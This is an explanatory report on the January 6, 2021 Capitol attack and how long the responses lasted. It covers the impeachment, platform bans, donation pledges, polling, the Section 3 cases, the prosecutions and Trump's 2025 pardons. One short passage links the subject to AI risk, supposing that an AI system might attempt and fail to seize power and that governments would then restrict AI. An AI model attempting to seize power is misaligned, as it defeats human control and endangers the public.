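# The aftermath of the January 6, 2021 Capitol attack and how long accountability lasted

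## The attack of January 6, 2021 and the responses to it

On January 6, 2021, a crowd of President Donald Trump's supporters broke into the United States Capitol in Washington while Congress was counting the electoral votes that would make Joe Biden president. The attack halted the count for about six hours. Congress finished before dawn, and Biden took office on January 20. Over the next four years, Congress, prosecutors, courts, companies and states responded with an impeachment, an investigation, about 1,600 prosecutions, sanctions and a new election law. Trump won the presidency again in 2024, and from January 2025 his administration undid much of this response, though some of the measures still stand. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed the last of the federal prosecutions of participants.

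### How the United States chooses a president

American voters elect a president indirectly, by choosing electors, the people each state appoints to cast its votes for president. A state's group of electors is called its slate. Each state has as many electors as it has members of the House and Senate combined, and the District of Columbia has three, for a total of 538. A candidate needs 270 to win. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives its whole slate to the winner of the statewide vote.

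The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024) sets out the remaining steps. The governor certifies the state's electors. The electors meet in their states in December, vote, and send signed certificates to Washington. On January 6 the House and Senate hold a joint session to open the certificates and count the votes. The vice president presides as president of the Senate and announces the winner.

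By then the result is normally settled, and the vice president's duties are largely ceremonial. But the joint session is the last formal step before the inauguration, and members of Congress can use it to challenge a state's votes. Under the 1887 rules in force in 2021, which Congress has since tightened, one representative and one senator could together force both chambers to stop and debate an objection. Congress could throw out a state's votes only by a majority in each chamber, and it had not done so since the nineteenth century.

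### The effort to overturn the 2020 result

Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232. Much of what is known about Trump's attempt to change that outcome comes from the *Executive Summary* of the House January 6th Select Committee, a temporary committee set up for that investigation, and the Justice Department's August 2024 *Superseding Indictment* of Trump. Prosecutors dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election, so no jury weighed the indictment. Jack Smith, the special counsel who led the case, wrote that the evidence would have convicted Trump, according to NPR's *Special counsel Jack Smith says evidence against Trump was enough to convict*. Much of the indictment quotes phone calls, emails and Vice President Mike Pence's notes, which are more reliable than the prosecutors' claims about what Trump privately believed.

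On election night Trump declared that he had won and alleged fraud, although his campaign manager had advised him that it was too early to know. He and his allies then went to court, where more than 60 federal and state rulings went against them, by the House January 6th Select Committee's count. A group of prominent Republicans who reviewed the cases found that judges had dismissed 30 of them after hearing evidence, not on technical grounds. Trump had appointed eleven of the judges who ruled against his side.

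Meanwhile Trump pressed state officials, many of them Republicans. On November 20 he met the leaders of Michigan's legislature in the Oval Office. Two days later he and one of his lawyers asked the speaker of the Arizona House to have the legislature replace Biden's electors with Trump's. On January 2 he told Georgia's secretary of state that he needed to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin there. All of them refused. The select committee's members wrote, in a passage that WHYY quoted, that the attempt "might have worked" if enough state officials had gone along.

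The next tactic was a second set of electors. On December 14, the day the lawful electors voted, Trump's would-be electors met in seven states that Biden had won (Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) and signed certificates claiming to be the real electors. The idea had begun in November as a precaution in case a recount in Wisconsin changed the result there. By December 6, the lawyer behind it was proposing to use such certificates in six states to create a dispute at the joint session. Prosecutors accepted that organisers had misled some signers into believing that the certificates would count only if Trump won in court.

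The plan depended on Pence acting on it on January 6. From Christmas Day to the morning of the count, Trump repeatedly asked him to reject Biden's electors or send the question back to the state legislatures. Pence answered that he had no such power. According to the indictment, Trump told him on January 1, "You're too honest." At a meeting on January 4, the lawyer promoting the plan conceded that "nobody's tested it before." The next day, the lawyer privately told Pence's counsel that the Supreme Court would reject it unanimously.

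Trump had been urging supporters since December 19 to come to Washington for the day of the count. He began speaking to them shortly before noon on January 6 at the Ellipse, a park near the White House. He repeated the fraud claims, said Pence could send the votes back, told the crowd to "fight like hell" and directed them to the Capitol. He also told them to make their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically", a phrase his defenders have stressed since.

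Just before 1 p.m. Pence announced that he would not reject votes on his own authority. The count began, and the two chambers separated to debate an objection to Arizona's votes. Outside, the crowd broke through the barriers and attacked the police. At 2:13 p.m. people broke into the building and the Senate stopped work; staff carried out the electoral certificates. At 2:24 Trump wrote on Twitter that Pence "didn't have the courage to do what should have been done." A minute later the Secret Service moved Pence to a secure location. Some in the crowd were chanting that he should be hanged. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Trump knew of the violence for more than three hours before he agreed to intervene, a period the select committee called "187 minutes of dereliction."

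The Senate resumed at 8:06 p.m. and the House at 9:02. The Senate rejected the objection to Arizona's votes by 93 to 6, and the House rejected it by 303 to 121. An objection to Pennsylvania's votes failed by 92 to 7 in the Senate and 282 to 138 in the House. At 3:41 a.m. on January 7, Pence announced that Biden had won.

### Deaths, injuries and costs

The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, reported in *Capitol Attack* (2023) that more than 2,000 people entered the building. It counted assaults on at least 174 police officers, 114 from the Capitol Police and 60 from the city's Metropolitan Police. Other official totals are lower, such as the Justice Department's (2025) figure of over 140, which uses an older count of about 80 for the Capitol Police. The injuries included brain trauma and broken ribs, according to a bipartisan Senate report cited by PBS.

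The number of deaths depends on what counts as a death from the attack. GAO put it at seven or more. Four were Trump supporters who died that day. According to The Washington Times (2021), police shot Ashli Babbitt, two men died of cardiovascular disease, and Rosanne Boyland died of a methamphetamine overdose. Capitol Police officer Brian Sicknick had two strokes after the attack. The city's chief medical examiner found that he died of natural causes, but said that the day's events had played a role in his condition. Totals of seven also include two officers who killed themselves afterwards. *The Jan. 6 commission hearings began with a falsehood*, a commentary in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that only Babbitt's death was a direct result of the assault. That is defensible if only the immediate physical cause counts, but it leaves out any death to which the day's events contributed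 less directly.

The Justice Department put losses from the siege at more than $2.8 million. GAO's estimate of about $2.7 billion is far higher because it also includes costs to the Capitol Police, the city and federal agencies, as well as money for later security and investigations. The GAO figure estimates the attack's cost to the public and vastly overstates the damage to the building if used for that purpose.

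### What to call it

Americans have not settled on a name for the day. Those who call it an attempted coup, or a self-coup (an attempt by a leader already in office to hold on to power illegally), look at the whole two-month effort. The select committee titled one chapter of its report "A coup in search of a legal theory," according to Good Morning America's *Jan. 6 final report reveals new details*. The term "insurrection" emphasizes force against the government. *Senate report details broad failures around Jan. 6 attack* (2021), in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, called the attack an insurrection and noted that the Senate's bipartisan report had avoided the word.

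Others think such terms exaggerate what was a riot. A commentator wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Brian Sicknick's death of 'natural causes' is yet more proof* that the day was "pretty bad" but nowhere near as bad as the media had portrayed it. Those who call it a protest that got out of hand point out that many people came to a lawful rally and never entered the Capitol. The Trump White House now gives an account of the day that is sympathetic to the defendants.

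These names conflict less than they seem to, since "riot" describes how a crowd behaved and "coup" describes what organisers wanted. Someone who followed the crowd through a broken door may have had no plan, but "a protest that got out of hand" is a poor description of what the organised groups did. Juries convicted leaders of the far-right Oath Keepers and Proud Boys of seditious conspiracy, the federal crime of agreeing to use force to oppose the government's authority or the execution of its laws.

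The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, has tried to answer the question by rule. Its Coup d'État Project is a registry of 975 coups, failed attempts and thwarted conspiracies around the world since 1945. In the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), the researchers list five criteria for including an event:

1. Some person or persons initiated it.
2. The target has meaningful control over national policy.
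3. There is a credible threat to the leaders' hold on power.
4. The means are illegal or irregular.
5. The effort is organised.

Two days after the attack, *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) left open how to classify it. The researchers could not yet tell whether the attackers meant to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt it, or whether anyone had organised the assault in advance. By January 27, court documents and first-hand accounts had persuaded them that it was an attempted dissident coup, meaning one begun by a small group of discontented people. In December 2022, after the select committee's hearings, they also classified it as an attempted auto-coup, their term for a self-coup, because of Trump's own part in it.

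Their definition is broad, as they acknowledge. Some social scientists reserve "coup" for plotters who hold government posts, and would classify an assault by civilians as insurgency or civil conflict. Even under that narrower definition, the events could be called an auto-coup, because Trump was president. The third criterion seems more debatable. The researchers thought the storming of the building obviously met it, but a crowd that held the Capitol for an afternoon could delay the count, not make anyone president. The case for a credible threat is stronger if it includes the pressure on state officials and Pence. GAO, the Justice Department and the Senate's bipartisan investigators all used the word "attack," which leaves open whether it was a coup.

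### The responses

The main responses were these:

- Party leaders condemned the attack, social media companies suspended Trump's accounts, and many corporations paused political donations.
- The House impeached Trump for inciting insurrection, and the Senate acquitted him.
- Voters and officials in several states tried to disqualify Trump from the 2024 ballot.
- A special counsel prosecuted Trump in federal court.
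- A House select committee investigated the attack and the effort behind it.
- Federal prosecutors charged about 1,583 people who took part.
- State prosecutors brought charges over the alternative slates of electors.
- Courts and professional bodies disciplined lawyers who had promoted the fraud claims.
- Police officers and others sued for damages.
- Congress rewrote the rules for counting electoral votes in the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022.
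- Congress and the Capitol Police strengthened security at the Capitol.

Clemency is the general term for pardons and commutations. In a pardon, a president forgives a federal crime, which ends the punishment and restores civil rights. A pardon does not cover state crimes. A commutation shortens a federal sentence but leaves the conviction in place. Only a court can vacate a conviction, after which it no longer exists in law. A dismissal ends a case, and a dismissal with prejudice also bars prosecutors from bringing the same charges again.

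Most January 6 defendants received full pardons in 2025, but Trump only commuted the 18-year sentence of Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers, so Rhodes left prison with his conviction intact. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to vacate it. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case that August, writing that he had no choice (ABC News, *Judge criticizes the Justice Department as he dismisses Jan. 6 seditious conspiracy*, 2026).

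Durability here means how long a response stays in force and keeps its effect after its adoption. A reversal is an official act that cancels a response or its effects, such as a pardon, a repeal, a dismissal or a reinstatement. Three measures make responses as different as a prison sentence and a statute comparable:

- The time from adoption to reversal, or to December 2026 if nobody has reversed the response.
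- Who held the power to reverse it. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a person or body whose agreement is needed before a policy can change. A president can pardon without anyone's agreement, whereas repealing a law normally takes both chambers of Congress and the president.
- What effect survived. No pardon gives back months already spent in prison, and a rule can stay on the books after officials have stopped applying it.

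Rhodes's sentence lasted less than two years, and the president had the power to end it on his own authority. The time Rhodes served and the record of his trial remain.

Writers on AI risk care about such outcomes because some of them expect that a failed attempt by an AI system to seize power would frighten governments into restricting AI. Those restrictions would protect people only while they remained in force.

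## Condemnation by party leaders, companies and the public

Within two weeks of the attack, senior Republicans had blamed Trump for it, the largest social media companies had cut off his accounts, and well over a hundred corporations had stopped or begun reviewing their political donations. Because these first sanctions required neither legal action nor anyone else's agreement, those who imposed them could act quickly and easily change their minds.

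### Republican leaders

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina senator and close ally of Trump, was the fastest to return to Trump's side. On the night of January 6 he told the Senate that he and Trump had had "a hell of a journey" and that he hated to see it end this way. "Count me out," he added. "Enough is enough." In The Washington Times's (2021) report that day, "count me out" referred to the effort to block Biden's votes, and Graham also called Trump a consequential president. Later accounts, including a NOTUS profile quoted in Political Wire's *Lindsey Graham’s Career of Contradictions* (2026), overstate the speech by treating it as a declaration that the alliance was over.

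On January 12 Graham flew to Texas with Trump on Air Force One. By the next day he was leading the effort to persuade Republican senators not to convict Trump, according to The Week's *Lindsey Graham is reportedly back in Trump's 'good graces'*. He voted to acquit, and blamed the impeachment on "passion and hatred against President Trump" in his office's *Graham on Acquittal in Senate Impeachment Trial* (2021). That summer he golfed regularly at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and advised Trump on his future, according to The New York Times' *Tap Dancing With Trump* (2021). He was still one of Trump's closest allies in Congress when he died in July 2026.

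Kevin McCarthy, who led the House Republicans, had voted for the objections to Biden's electors. On January 13 he told the House that Trump "bears responsibility" for the attack, but he voted against impeachment the same day. Eight days later he told reporters that he did not believe Trump had provoked it, and on January 28 he visited Trump at Mar-a-Lago. In May, House Republicans removed Liz Cheney of Wyoming from their third-ranking leadership post after she had voted to impeach Trump and kept criticising him.

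Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, went furthest in his criticism of Trump. On January 19 he said that the mob "was fed lies" and that Trump and other powerful people had provoked it. The Congressional Record's *Trial of Donald J. Trump, President of the United States* (2021) records that on February 13, the last day of the impeachment trial, he voted to acquit Trump and then called him "practically and morally responsible" for provoking the attack. Twelve days later, when an interviewer asked whether he would support Trump as the party's nominee in 2024, he said "Absolutely." He endorsed Trump in March 2024.

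McConnell never took back what he had said about January 6, and in January 2025 he criticised the pardons for people who had attacked police officers. But his judgement of Trump no longer affected whom he supported.

The party organisation went from condemning Trump to punishing his critics. In February 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) censured Cheney and Representative Adam Kinzinger of Illinois for serving on the select committee. Its resolution accused them of helping to persecute citizens engaged in "legitimate political discourse." The RNC's chair later said the phrase did not refer to the violence at the Capitol.

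### The platform bans

Twitter locked Trump's account for 12 hours on January 6, after he posted a video that repeated his fraud claims and praised the rioters. On January 8 it banned him permanently, citing "the risk of further incitement of violence," as PBS reported. Facebook first blocked him for a day, then on January 7 suspended his Facebook and Instagram accounts indefinitely. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the risks of letting Trump post during the transfer of power were too great. YouTube suspended his channel on January 12 for breaking its rules against inciting violence, according to FOX 5 DC's *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump’s lawsuit* (2025).

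Facebook then referred its decision to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company had set up to review its content decisions. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension but objected that it was open-ended. In *Former President Trump's suspension*, the board called the penalty "indeterminate and standardless" and told Facebook to choose one that its own rules provided for. In Facebook's reply, *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*, Clegg (2021) defended the ban as "necessary and right" and noted that the board had not specified how long it should last. In June the company set the suspension at two years from January 7, 2021, after which it would reassess the risk to public safety.

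| Platform | Start of the ban | Account restored | Length | Settlement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | January 8, 2021 | November 19, 2022 | 680 days | About $10 million |
| Facebook and Instagram | January 7, 2021 | February 9, 2023 | 763 days | $25 million |
| YouTube | January 12, 2021 | March 17, 2023 | 794 days | $24.5 million |

Twitter's ban on Trump, announced as permanent, was the shortest of the three. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and restored the account after a narrow majority of users voted for it in an online poll. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, waited until its two-year ban had run out and announced on January 25, 2023 that Trump could return. It set heavier penalties for any new violations but dropped them in July 2024. YouTube had set no end date for its ban. When it restored the channel, it said it had weighed the continuing risk of violence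 against voters' chance to hear equally from the major candidates.

The bans kept Trump away from his largest online audiences for about two years, but he continued to make public statements and opened his own network, Truth Social, in February 2022. After Twitter restored his account, he did not post on Twitter again until August 2023.

Trump had sued all three companies in July 2021, claiming that they had censored him. His case was weak because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and a federal judge dismissed the suit against Twitter in 2022. After he returned to office, Meta settled in January 2025, X in February and YouTube in September (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *YouTube settles Trump lawsuit for $24.5 million*, 2025). Together they agreed to pay about $59.5 million.

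Al Jazeera's *YouTube to pay $24.5m to settle lawsuit over Trump’s account suspension* reported that $22 million of YouTube's settlement was paid on Trump's behalf to the Trust for the National Mall, a nonprofit overseeing the construction of a White House ballroom. The other $2.5 million went to his fellow plaintiffs. Most of Meta's payment was for his presidential library. The companies had restored his accounts by 2023, and in 2025 they went further by paying to end the lawsuits over the suspensions.

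### Corporate donations

In all, 147 Republicans (139 representatives and eight senators) had voted to sustain at least one objection to Biden's electors. On January 10, 2021, the newsletter Popular Information reported that three organisations would stop donating to them: the hotel company Marriott, the regional bank Commerce Bancshares, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers. AT&T, Comcast, American Express, Amazon and others soon followed. The chemical company Dow was unusually specific, promising to withhold money for a full election cycle, two years for representatives and up to six for senators.

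Other companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Microsoft, at first paused donations to both parties. This was easier to promise in a year without a general election. It also treated members of Congress who had accepted the result the same as those who had tried to overturn it.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group critical of Trump, then used Federal Election Commission filings to track donations from corporate and trade-association political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies may legally give to candidates. It counted money for the objectors' campaigns, for other committees they controlled, and for the two national party committees that help elect House and Senate Republicans. By January 2022 CREW had found about $18 million from more than 700 companies and industry groups, and nearly all of the 147 objectors had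 received some.

This is good evidence that corporate donations continued, but it overstates how many companies broke a promise. Many of the donors had made no promise, and the party committees also support Republicans who voted to accept the result. Boeing is a clearer case because it paused its donations after the attack and was among the largest donors in CREW's count a year later.

Public pressure could still change a company's policy for a time. In June 2021 the news site Axios reported that Toyota had given $55,000 to 37 members of Congress who had objected to certifying the 2020 election. Toyota at first said that members should not be judged by that one vote. Two weeks later, after an outcry, it said it would stop donating to them. In 2025 Toyota gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration, as did Amazon and Meta. The inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than twice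 the previous record.

The pledges probably put little pressure on the objectors. A PAC may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, and individual donors more than made up the loss for some of the best-known members. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the first senator to say he would object, raised about $3 million in the first three months of 2021, far more than in a comparable period before.

### Public opinion

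Americans became less likely to blame Trump for the attack over the following year. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,360 adults between January 8 and 12, 2021 and found that 52 percent thought he bore a lot of responsibility for the violence and destruction at the Capitol. When Pew asked again a year later, 43 percent thought so. The share who thought he bore none rose from 24 to 32 percent overall, and from 46 to 57 percent among Republicans and those leaning Republican.

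In a December 2021 poll by The Washington Post and the University of Maryland, 60 percent of adults said Trump bore a great deal or a good amount of responsibility for the attack, rather than just some or none. By December 2023, that share had fallen to 53 percent. Republicans accounted for much of the change, falling from 27 to 14 percent. Each poll surveyed about a thousand people, so the overall drop is not far outside the margin of error, but it matches Pew's trend.

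Republicans also came to see the attack as less serious. In CBS News polls, the share of Republicans who strongly disapproved of the people who forced their way into the Capitol fell from 51 percent in January 2021 to 30 percent in January 2024. Most of the public still disapproved.

Trump's pardons were unpopular. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, taken just before he took office in January 2025, about two in ten adults favoured pardoning most of the people who took part in the attack and about six in ten opposed it. Responses depended heavily on how the question was worded. When a Washington Post-Ipsos poll that February separated the defendants by offence, 83 percent opposed pardoning those convicted of violent crimes, but only 55 percent opposed pardoning those convicted of nonviolent ones.

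Public condemnation therefore lasted longer than the bans or the donation pledges, and it weakened mostly among Republicans. It did not stop Trump from winning in 2024, when many voters cared more about other issues, such as prices, and it could not directly limit his use of the pardon power afterward.

### The Republicans who voted against Trump

Ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump in January 2021, and seven Republican senators voted to convict him a month later. Only one of the 17, Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, will still be in Congress when the new members take their seats in January 2027.

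| What happened | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Retired or resigned | Anthony Gonzalez, John Katko, Adam Kinzinger, Fred Upton, Dan Newhouse | Richard Burr, Pat Toomey, Ben Sasse, Mitt Romney |
| Lost a primary | Liz Cheney, Jaime Herrera Beutler, Peter Meijer, Tom Rice | Bill Cassidy |
| Lost to a Democrat | David Valadao | Susan Collins |
| Remains in office | None | Lisa Murkowski |

Trump's revenge explains the outcomes for some of the 17 in the table, but not all. All four House members who lost primaries in 2022 lost to challengers Trump had endorsed, as The Daily Beast noted, and Cheney lost by 37 points. But Burr and Toomey had announced their retirements before the attack, so their votes to convict were not why they left the Senate.

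Other departures are harder to classify, since a member who expects to lose may prefer to retire. Upton had already left the race by June 2022. NewsNation's *Where are the 10 Republicans who voted to impeach?* quotes him as saying that month that Trump still appealed to most Republican voters and would be difficult to beat. Newhouse announced his retirement in December 2025 and said he was leaving with "no reservations or remorse," according to Fox News.

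Election rules seem to have helped the Republicans who kept their seats after voting to impeach or convict Trump. Newhouse and Valadao represented Washington and California, where candidates of all parties run in one primary and the top two advance. In 2024 Newhouse won the general election with 53 percent against another Republican, Jerrod Sessler, whom Trump supported. Murkowski won in 2022 under Alaska's system, which sends four candidates to a general election where voters rank them. Both systems let Democrats and independents help a Republican whom many in the party wanted to remove. But Herrera Beutler lost under Washington's rules, finishing third in the primary.

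Louisiana also used to put all candidates on one ballot, but it brought back party primaries for its 2026 Senate race. Cassidy, who had voted to convict Trump, spent a year trying to keep Trump from opposing him, but Trump endorsed Representative Julia Letlow. In the May primary, Letlow won nearly 45 percent of the vote, state treasurer John Fleming about 28 percent and Cassidy nearly 25 percent, according to *US Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary* (Beaumont and Brook, 2026). Only the top two advanced, so Cassidy was eliminated, and Letlow beat Fleming in the runoff.

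Republicans' careers could also end for reasons other than the 2021 vote. Beaumont and Brook also reported that Trump-backed challengers defeated Representative Thomas Massie, Senator John Cornyn and five Indiana state senators that spring. Neither Massie nor Cornyn had voted against Trump in the second impeachment. But the candidates Trump endorsed for governor in Iowa and Georgia lost their primaries in June.

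Collins and Valadao lost for nearly the opposite reason. Both survived their primaries and then lost in November 2026, when voters turned against Trump's party. In Maine, which Trump had lost by about seven points in 2024, the Democrat Troy Jackson beat Collins. Shepherd (2026), in *‘This is it’*, attributed her defeat to an anti-Trump wave. "Everybody ignores the fact that I voted to convict him," Collins complained afterwards, quoted in Raw Story's *Susan Collins' disgraceful pity party shows she's blind to the mess* (2026).

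Valadao lost to the Democrat Randy Villegas by more than 35 points. *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation* (Miller, 2026) attributed the Republican losses in the state largely to Proposition 50, a redistricting plan backed by the Democratic governor. Voting against Trump in 2021 did not protect either of them from voters angry with him in 2026.

Murkowski is not up for re-election until 2028. In November 2026, she ruled out caucusing with Senate Democrats and was seeking to succeed Collins as the top Republican on the committee that controls federal spending (Garcia, 2026, *Murkowski has ‘no intention of caucusing with the Democrats’ after Peltola win*).

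### Did leaders lead voters, or follow them?

Condemnation of Trump may have faded because Republican leaders stopped criticising him and their voters followed. Alternatively, the voters may never have turned against him, and the leaders resumed supporting him once they realised this. The order of events can help decide between these explanations.

Pew finished its first survey on January 12, 2021, the day before McCarthy told the House that Trump bore responsibility for the attack and nine days before he backed away from that statement. Only 18 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners then thought Trump bore a lot of responsibility, and 46 percent thought he bore none. Most of those voters had never joined in the condemnation, so party leaders did not talk them out of it. Graham had an early warning of this when Trump supporters, angry that he had accepted Biden's victory, harassed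 him in the days before he flew to Texas.

Cassidy's defeat is also evidence against the idea that leaders, at least those in Congress, were in charge. The Senate leadership preferred him (Touchberry, 2026, *Trump-backed Letlow takes on Fleming in Louisiana Senate runoff*), but three quarters of the primary voters chose someone else.

But the share of Republicans who thought Trump bore no responsibility rose by 11 points in the year after the leaders retreated, and the share who strongly disapproved of the rioters kept falling for at least three years. The likeliest cause is Trump, the leader Republican voters trusted most. He kept saying that the election had been stolen and came to describe January 6 as "a day of love."

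Loyalty to Trump probably limited what other Republican leaders could say, and their silence then seems to have left his version of the day with little opposition inside the party. It is impossible to know whether steady condemnation from McConnell and McCarthy would have changed many minds, because neither kept it up. Cheney and Kinzinger did, and the party censured both.

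## Impeachment, disqualification and federal prosecution of Donald Trump

A Senate conviction could have led to Trump being barred from holding office again, and Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, could also have disqualified him. A criminal conviction on the charges federal prosecutors chose might have put him in prison but would not have kept him off the ballot. The Senate acquitted him in February 2021. In March 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not disqualify him, and federal prosecutors dropped their case after he won the election that November.

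### The second impeachment

The House can impeach a president, or formally accuse him, by a simple majority. The Senate then tries the case, and conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present. The only penalties are removal from office and a ban on holding federal office again. The Senate votes on the ban separately after a conviction, and by its own precedent needs only a simple majority. It has imposed the ban on three people, all judges.

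On January 13, 2021, a week before Trump's term ended, the House impeached him by 232 to 197. Every Democrat and ten Republicans voted for a single charge, "incitement of insurrection." They based it on his speech at the Ellipse, his earlier claims of election fraud and his call asking Georgia's secretary of state to "find" votes. The House held no hearings first, and Trump's defenders complained that he had no chance to answer. Democrats replied that the evidence was public and that the members voting had been in the Capitol during the attack.

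McConnell ran the Senate until January 20 and declined to call it back early. He said the three previous presidential trials had lasted 83, 37 and 21 days, so a fair one could not finish in a week. Trump was a private citizen when the trial opened on February 9, and his lawyers argued that the Senate therefore had no power to try him.

Opponents of trying Trump after he left office argued that, under Article II of the Constitution, a president "shall be removed from Office" on conviction, and a former president cannot be removed. They read the ban on future office as a penalty the Senate could add to removal but not impose alone. They also warned that a hostile majority could otherwise impeach any former official it feared as a candidate, however long ago that person had served.

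The House members who acted as prosecutors answered that Trump was still president when the House impeached him, and that the Constitution gives the Senate the power to try "all" impeachments. They had a precedent from 1876, when the Senate voted that it could try William Belknap, a secretary of war who had resigned just before the House impeached him for corruption. Their best argument was that if the Senate could not try former officials, an official could escape a ban on holding office again by resigning, and there would be a "January exception" that let a president do as he liked in his last weeks.

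Most legal scholars who had studied the question agreed that the Senate could try a former president, and the Senate voted 56 to 44 that it could. But senators who lost that vote could still acquit on the ground that the Senate lacked jurisdiction, as many had done in Belknap's case. Trump's lawyers also argued that the First Amendment protected the speech and that "fight" was ordinary political language. On February 13, 57 senators voted to convict and 43 to acquit, which left conviction 10 votes short of the 67 it needed.

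McConnell was among those who said the Senate could not convict a former president. After calling Trump responsible for the attack, he told the Senate that Trump "didn't get away with anything yet," because former presidents still had to answer to the criminal courts. One of Trump's lawyers had similarly argued at the trial that the remedy for a former president's crimes was to arrest him.

If ten more senators had voted to convict Trump, the Senate could then have banned him from future office by a simple majority, which is fewer than the 57 votes cast for conviction. The ban would probably have been the hardest response to January 6 to reverse, because the president's pardon power does not extend to impeachments and the Constitution contains no procedure for lifting a ban the Senate has imposed. Trump might still have challenged it in court, since a few scholars doubt that such a ban covers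 the presidency.

### Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment

Trump's opponents then turned to Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which required no Senate trial. The amendment was ratified in 1868, and Section 3 was meant to keep former Confederates out of power. It bars from state and federal office anyone who swore to support the Constitution as a legislator or official and then "engaged in insurrection or rebellion" against it, or helped its enemies. Congress can lift the ban by a two-thirds vote of each house, and in 1872 it did so for most of the former Confederates whom the section had barred.

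In September 2023, four Republican and two unaffiliated voters in Colorado sued to keep Trump off the state's Republican primary ballot. After a five-day trial, a judge found that he had engaged in insurrection but ruled that Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment did not cover the presidency, which is not among the offices it names. In December the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that Section 3 did cover the presidency and ordered Trump off the ballot, but it suspended the order while he appealed. Maine's secretary of state and a judge in Illinois also ruled against him that winter.

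On March 4, 2024, the day before Colorado's primary, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Trump in *Trump v. Anderson*. It held that states cannot enforce Section 3 against candidates for federal office. It did not decide whether Trump had engaged in insurrection.

The court's unsigned opinion gave several reasons:

- The Fourteenth Amendment took power away from the states. The justices found it implausible that the same amendment had silently given states control over who could run for president.
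- Congress may lift a ban at any time, including after an election. It did so in 1868 for Nelson Tift, whom Georgia voters had just elected to the House. If states could bar candidates beforehand, Congress would have to act before anyone voted.
- States removed their own officials under Section 3 in the 1860s, but the justices knew of only one state that had tried to enforce it against a would-be federal officeholder.
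- States have different rules of evidence and procedure, so the same candidate could be eligible in one state and ineligible in the next.

Five justices went further, writing that Section 3 needs some procedure for deciding whom it covers and that Congress must supply one by legislation for federal offices. They cited a senator who complained in 1869 that hundreds of men were holding office in violation of the section because nobody had a way to enforce it.

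Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that states lacked the power but thought the court should have stopped there. Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson made the same objection more sharply, accusing the majority of trying to "insulate all alleged insurrectionists" from future challenges. They asked why the Constitution would require two-thirds of Congress to lift a ban if a simple majority could make the ban useless by declining to pass a law. The majority did not really answer this. Its view also left the decision to a Congress where Republicans controlled the House and Trump was about to become their nominee.

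Few federal laws for enforcing the ban remained. An 1870 law had let federal attorneys sue to remove officials who held office in violation of Section 3, but Congress later repealed it. The only law still in force that the majority could cite was a criminal statute against insurrection, which bars anyone convicted under it from holding federal office.

Jack Smith, the special counsel prosecuting Trump, decided not to use that statute before the Supreme Court ruled out the states' route. *Notes on the Smith Report, Vol. 1* (Jurecic and Parloff, 2025) sets out his reasons. Prosecutors had apparently not charged anyone under the statute in more than a century, and Smith's team found no case against a person who had used a government position to keep power instead of attacking the government from outside. The team thought it could reasonably argue that Trump's speech had incited the violence,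 but it had no direct evidence, such as an admission, that he had intended the full extent of it. Smith had other charges that did not require proving this, so he used those.

Section 3 did disqualify a much less powerful official, Couy Griffin, a commissioner in Otero County, New Mexico, and the founder of the group Cowboys for Trump. On January 6 he climbed over barriers onto the Capitol grounds and addressed the crowd through a bullhorn, but he did not enter the building. A federal judge convicted him of misdemeanour trespassing on restricted grounds. In September 2022, after residents sued, a state judge found that he had taken part in an insurrection, removed him from the county commission and barred him from office for life. He was the first official in more than a century to be removed by a court under Section 3.

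Griffin appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear his case two weeks after it ruled for Trump. The two outcomes are legally consistent because the justices had said that states may disqualify people from *state* office, but they are hard to defend as a judgment of who was more responsible. Trump's 2025 pardons covered Griffin's federal conviction, but a pardon does not cancel a state court's civil judgment, and Section 3 gives Congress the power to lift its ban.

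### Jack Smith's prosecution

On November 15, 2022, Trump announced that he was running for president again. Three days later, Attorney General Merrick Garland appointed Jack Smith as special counsel, a prosecutor who works with more independence than usual in cases where the Justice Department's leaders may have a conflict of interest. Garland had a possible conflict because he served a president who expected to face Trump in the election. Smith took over two investigations, one into the effort to overturn the 2020 result and the other into classified documents that Trump had kept after leaving office.

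| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11, 2021 | Garland becomes attorney general |
| April 2022 | The FBI opens an investigation of the alternative electors |
| November 18, 2022 | Garland appoints Smith |
| August 1, 2023 | A grand jury indicts Trump |
| December 13, 2023 | The trial judge pauses the case for Trump's immunity appeal |
| July 1, 2024 | The Supreme Court rules on immunity |
| November 5, 2024 | Trump wins the election |
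| November 25, 2024 | Smith asks the judge to dismiss the case, and she does |

The indictment had four counts. Bloomberg Government's *Jack Smith Tells Congress Trump Is Seeking Revenge for Probe* lists three of them: conspiracy to defraud the United States, obstruction of an official proceeding, and conspiracy against citizens' right to have their votes counted. The fourth was conspiracy to obstruct the proceeding. Prosecutors described six co-conspirators but charged only Trump, who pleaded not guilty. His lawyers asked for a trial in April 2026, but Judge Tanya Chutkan chose March 4, 2024.

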